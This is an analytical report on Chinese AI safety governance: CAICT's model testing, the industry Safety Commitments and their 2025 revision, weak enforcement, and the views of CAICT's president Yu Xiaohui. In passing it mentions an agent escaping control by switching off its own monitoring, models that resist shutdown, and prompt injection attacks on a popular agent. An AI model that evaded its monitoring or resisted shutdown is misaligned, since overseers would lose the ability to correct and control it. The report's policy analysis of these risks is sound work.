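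The pilot addresses the right weaknesses, but it covers one product, and Phoenix's account gives no premium, policy limit or claims. It may be most useful later, when claims start to show whether the products that CAICT considers safer cause fewer losses. It could also help with independence, although Ao did not make this argument. If CAICT grades an insured agent too generously, PICC may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a financial reason to question the grade.

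Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, proposes a more thorough change in *建立以实践为标准的人工智能评价体系* (2026), an article for Guangming Daily. Liu argues that evaluators should assess the whole system in which a model works, including its data, tools and human reviewers, and should continue through purchase, validation and operation. In high-risk fields, a system should have to pass a controlled trial before use. Liu also wants each industry to build a bank of real tasks, with private details removed, and to keep the tasks confidential and rotate them. Rotating secret tasks would make it harder for developers to train on the AI Safety Benchmark, though Liu wasn't writing about CAICT.

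CAICT already tests continuously where the measurements are simple. In 2025 it monitored 11 Chinese platforms that offered DeepSeek's R1. Between February and September, the average share of successful requests rose from 87.01% to 99.36%, and the wait for the first output fell from 3.07 seconds to 1.02. Continuous safety testing would take more work because someone has to judge the answers. It would be easier to print the exact version on every certificate and require a new test when the developer changes the underlying model.

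## Yu Xiaohui, company commitments and national policy

A CAICT test can show that a model is risky, but it doesn't oblige the developer to act. Under the Safety Commitments, companies voluntarily accept some obligations. CAICT drafted the text and published it through AIIA in December 2024, according to CAICT's January 2026 safety governance report. By July 2025, Yu Xiaohui was both CAICT's president and AIIA's secretary-general. He presented the pledges in public and said his team had persuaded companies to make them. CAICT credits the drafting to the institution, so the wording can't be attributed to him personally.

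### What the companies promised

Seventeen companies were the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business, and younger model developers such as Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek ("DeepQuest" in the English list). China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom also signed. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not in this first group. CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026 but did not name the new ones.

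The table sets out the six commitments. The last column lists decisions that the text leaves open.

| Commitment | What each company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | To name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks from development to deployment | How much risk to accept |
| Model testing | To have red teams, who play the part of attackers, test models before release or update | Which tests to run and what counts as passing |
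| Data | To deal with poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it | Which tools to use |
| Infrastructure | To run regular penetration tests and prepare for emergencies | How often to test |
| Transparency | To tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries | How much detail to give |
| Frontier research | To study risks such as bias or "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings | Which risks to study and how much to spend |

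If a red team finds that a new model gives usable instructions for making a poison and the company releases it anyway, the company has still kept its promise to test. Whether it has broken its promise to manage risk depends on a baseline it set for itself.

The Chinese commitments differ from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments mainly in leaving out red lines. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers made the Frontier commitments around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, promising to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found the two texts otherwise very similar, sometimes identically worded, and thought that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese pledges go further on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Singer suggests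 that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. That is a guess about motives, though it fits CAICT's habit of presenting safety as a condition for growth.

A more basic objection is that the two groups of companies may mean different things by safety. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville points to standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, with input from 10 of the 17 signatories. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. They also list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Colville concludes that the pledges probably reflect the same priority on political security.

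The overlap in companies doesn't prove this, because a firm can test for both political content and poisoned data. The pledges never mention political content, but they also don't specify what red teams should look for. Every company must already meet the regulator's standards before it launches a model in China, so the easiest way to keep the promise to test would be to count the tests done to meet those standards. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this worry. After talking to people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin reported that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own.

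### What the July 2025 framework changed

Yu presented an extended version of the pledges at the same conference a year earlier, on 26 July 2025. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development joined him. The host was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CAICT's statement, which the security news site Secrss reposted with the full text, lists international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks as additions to the 2024 pledges.

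The new seventh commitment, on cooperation, calls for companies to take part in global dialogue, share experience of identifying and reducing risks, and teach the public about AI. It does not require them to report incidents abroad or let foreign evaluators test their models.

The change on frontier risks is harder to judge, because the framework strengthened the wording on misuse but dropped the wording closest to loss of control. The sixth commitment now calls for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and for preventing abuse in high-risk situations. The new text omits the 2024 line about studying bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. A person who uses a model to plan a chemical attack is misusing it, but an agent can escape control without anyone intending harm, for example by switching off its own monitoring.

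CAICT was still interested in the subject, since its January 2026 report discusses models that resist shutdown. The omission may simply come from editing. Still, anyone who cites the framework as a Chinese industry pledge on loss of control is relying on a line that has been removed.

It is also unclear whom the framework binds. The companies launched the 2024 pledges in their own names, but CnAISDA's members launched this version, and the published text does not list any company signatories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats the framework as a second round of commitments and calls DeepSeek conspicuously absent. If companies were not asked to sign, DeepSeek's absence means little. DeepSeek could also have been among the firms that published their safety practices that month, because CAICT's report gives the number of firms but not their names.

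### Disclosure and enforcement

In July 2025 CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. It has made more progress on disclosure than on testing. Eighteen companies published 43 examples of what they were doing under the six original commitments, including how they organised their safety teams, set risk baselines, ran red-team tests and responded to emergencies.

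Eighteen companies each made six commitments, for a total of 108. If each example illustrates one commitment, the 43 examples cover at most 40% of them. The companies also chose what to publish, and they are unlikely to have included commitments they neglected.

Testing could fill that gap, but in January 2026 CAICT still described it as something for the future. It suggested that industry could use trial environments or outside partners to check that disclosures were true and that the measures worked. It cited a Singapore pilot as an example of testing under a shared framework. Companies from several countries had their AI systems tested, and the organisers published a report on common problems. CAICT already has the engineers and test sets to do something similar.

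Searches up to early December 2026 turned up no second round of disclosures, no test results tied to the commitments and no finding that any signatory had broken them. The lack of such a finding isn't good evidence of compliance, because the text names nobody to hear complaints or decide whether a promise has been broken. The companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text sets no penalty.

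The developers of all 15 models in CAICT's July 2025 coding assessment had signed these pledges. The medium and high risk grades in that assessment did not breach them, because the companies had promised to test their models rather than to reach a particular result.

The Seoul commitments have had enforcement problems too. AI Frontiers describes compliance with them as patchy worldwide and says that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. But outsiders can at least check whether a company has published its red lines. CAICT could make its own pledges easier to check by asking every signatory to publish its risk baseline, the date of its last red-team test and what it changed as a result.

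### CAICT at international safety meetings

CAICT officials have used the pledges to represent China abroad. At a CnAISDA event during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, CAICT vice president Wei Liang presented the pledges and the AI Safety Benchmark as examples of what Chinese industry was doing. Wei also described China's work on safety standards and its contributions to international standards bodies, according to Guangming Online.

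At the same event Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called for powerful AI systems to pass a safety review before deployment, like the reviews required for medicines and nuclear facilities. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe enough to release, whereas the pledges Wei described let them decide that for themselves.

CnAISDA's website lists Wei Kai as one of its leaders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Hu Naying and a colleague, Guo Sumin, among its members, experts and contributors. These roles give CAICT access to foreign researchers, but CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget when AI Frontiers examined it in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government backed the network mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

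At the July 2026 conference, Triolo, who had also attended the year before, saw CAICT as one part of a maturing network in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the technical infrastructure for testing and other institutions work on standards and governance. He also saw signs that Chinese discussion of safety was moving beyond social stability towards the risks that dominate Western debate. Graylin's account of the labs is less hopeful, but both accounts can be right, because specialist institutes may take up a problem well before companies change how they work.

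### Yu on the AI frontier

Yu set out his own views in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), an article on the AI frontier and international competition that he signed as CAICT's president. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published it in May. The journal's readers include the officials who carry out Party policy. Yu endorses the national "AI+" campaign, which aims to spread AI through the economy, and the Party's call to take the lead in industrial applications.

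He is confident about China's position. He cites CAICT monitoring showing that the time between versions of the best models has shrunk from months to weeks since 2024. He writes that leading Chinese firms and research teams can often match or overtake key technologies within one or two of these version cycles. He sees China's factories as its other advantage. The country has every industrial category in the UN's classification, so its industries create demand for many specialised AI systems and supply the data to improve them.

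The claim about catching up could be true even if Chinese labs never closed the gap. If a rival releases a new version every six weeks and a Chinese lab takes two cycles to match each one, the lab stays 12 weeks behind. CAICT's own tests still showed Chinese models behind in reasoning in December 2025. Practitioners also told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that training the most advanced models still relied largely on foreign hardware.

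Yu is more persuasive on cost. He argues that larger models still perform better, but each increase in spending brings less improvement, so efficient engineering matters more. He cites DeepSeek as an example. He says the cost of running mainstream models has fallen 99% over three years, and that this has led to wider use and higher revenue. If prices fell as far as costs, use would have to grow more than a hundredfold for revenue to rise.

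Yu discusses safety under the third heading of his survey of trends, on how AI is changing work and daily life. He points to an agent nicknamed "Crayfish" (小龙虾), which became popular worldwide in early 2026. Its permissions could be unclear, it could leak sensitive information, and attackers could exploit it through prompt injection or by planting malicious code in components it depended on. These are practical problems that CAICT can test for. He also mentions fears about jobs. Yu says AI is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution", but he treats this as a source of speed rather than a possible danger. His evidence is shorter release cycles, larger models and better performance, none of which shows that models are improving themselves.

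Yu had put more weight on safety at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, on 25 March. He said that AI companies in China and abroad had a significant responsibility to make large models and agents more secure. He discussed a popular open-source agent called "lobster", apparently the same product, and said that many people were eager to try it but didn't understand it well. He saw this enthusiasm as both a source of China's progress and a reason for companies to take care.

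Searches found no established outlet that reported these remarks. The account comes from GMT8 Press' *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026), a short item in unreliable English on a news-flash site. It quotes Yu as saying that mainstream language models "are about 15% to 30%" in tests, but doesn't specify what the tests measured. The figure could be a hallucination rate or the share of attacks that succeeded, so it can't be reliably cited as either.

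Yu's two statements are compatible. At Boao he discussed what companies owe their users, and in *Qiushi* he discussed a national contest. In both he treated safety as something companies can improve while AI spreads quickly. Neither the Boao report nor the *Qiushi* survey of trends repeats CAICT's 2021 call for caution about research on general intelligence.

### Yu at the ministry

As vice minister, Yu has so far spoken publicly about AI mainly in connection with telecoms networks. At the September 2026 exhibition in Beijing, he called for closer integration of AI with communications, early study of how AI would transform the networks, more computing capacity and better links between computing centres. Xinhua's short report of the speech does not mention AI safety. However, he was addressing a telecoms audience, and a brief search found no other statement by him on AI since his appointment,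 so there is too little evidence to conclude that he has dropped AI safety.

The government promoted Yu from head of CAICT to vice minister at MIIT, the ministry that oversees CAICT. He knows the tests and pledges first-hand, but the promotion doesn't show that he is responsible for AI. C114, a telecoms news site, listed him among the ministry's leaders at a meeting on advanced manufacturing on 18 September, but didn't give his portfolio. His speeches suggest but don't confirm that he handles telecoms.

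The claim that CAICT has gained influence is also only an inference. Yu could be receptive to its proposals, but CAICT has lost its president, and MIIT doesn't control every important decision. Developers must file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, a separate body, before launching them.

Better evidence of CAICT's influence comes from 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge. Singer argues that these recommendations became the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the Safety Commitments follow the same path, officials will have to settle what the companies left open, such as how dangerous a model must be before its developer is barred from releasing it. A ministry rule that settled these questions, or that required companies to pass CAICT's tests,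 would be much stronger evidence of the academy's influence than Yu's promotion.
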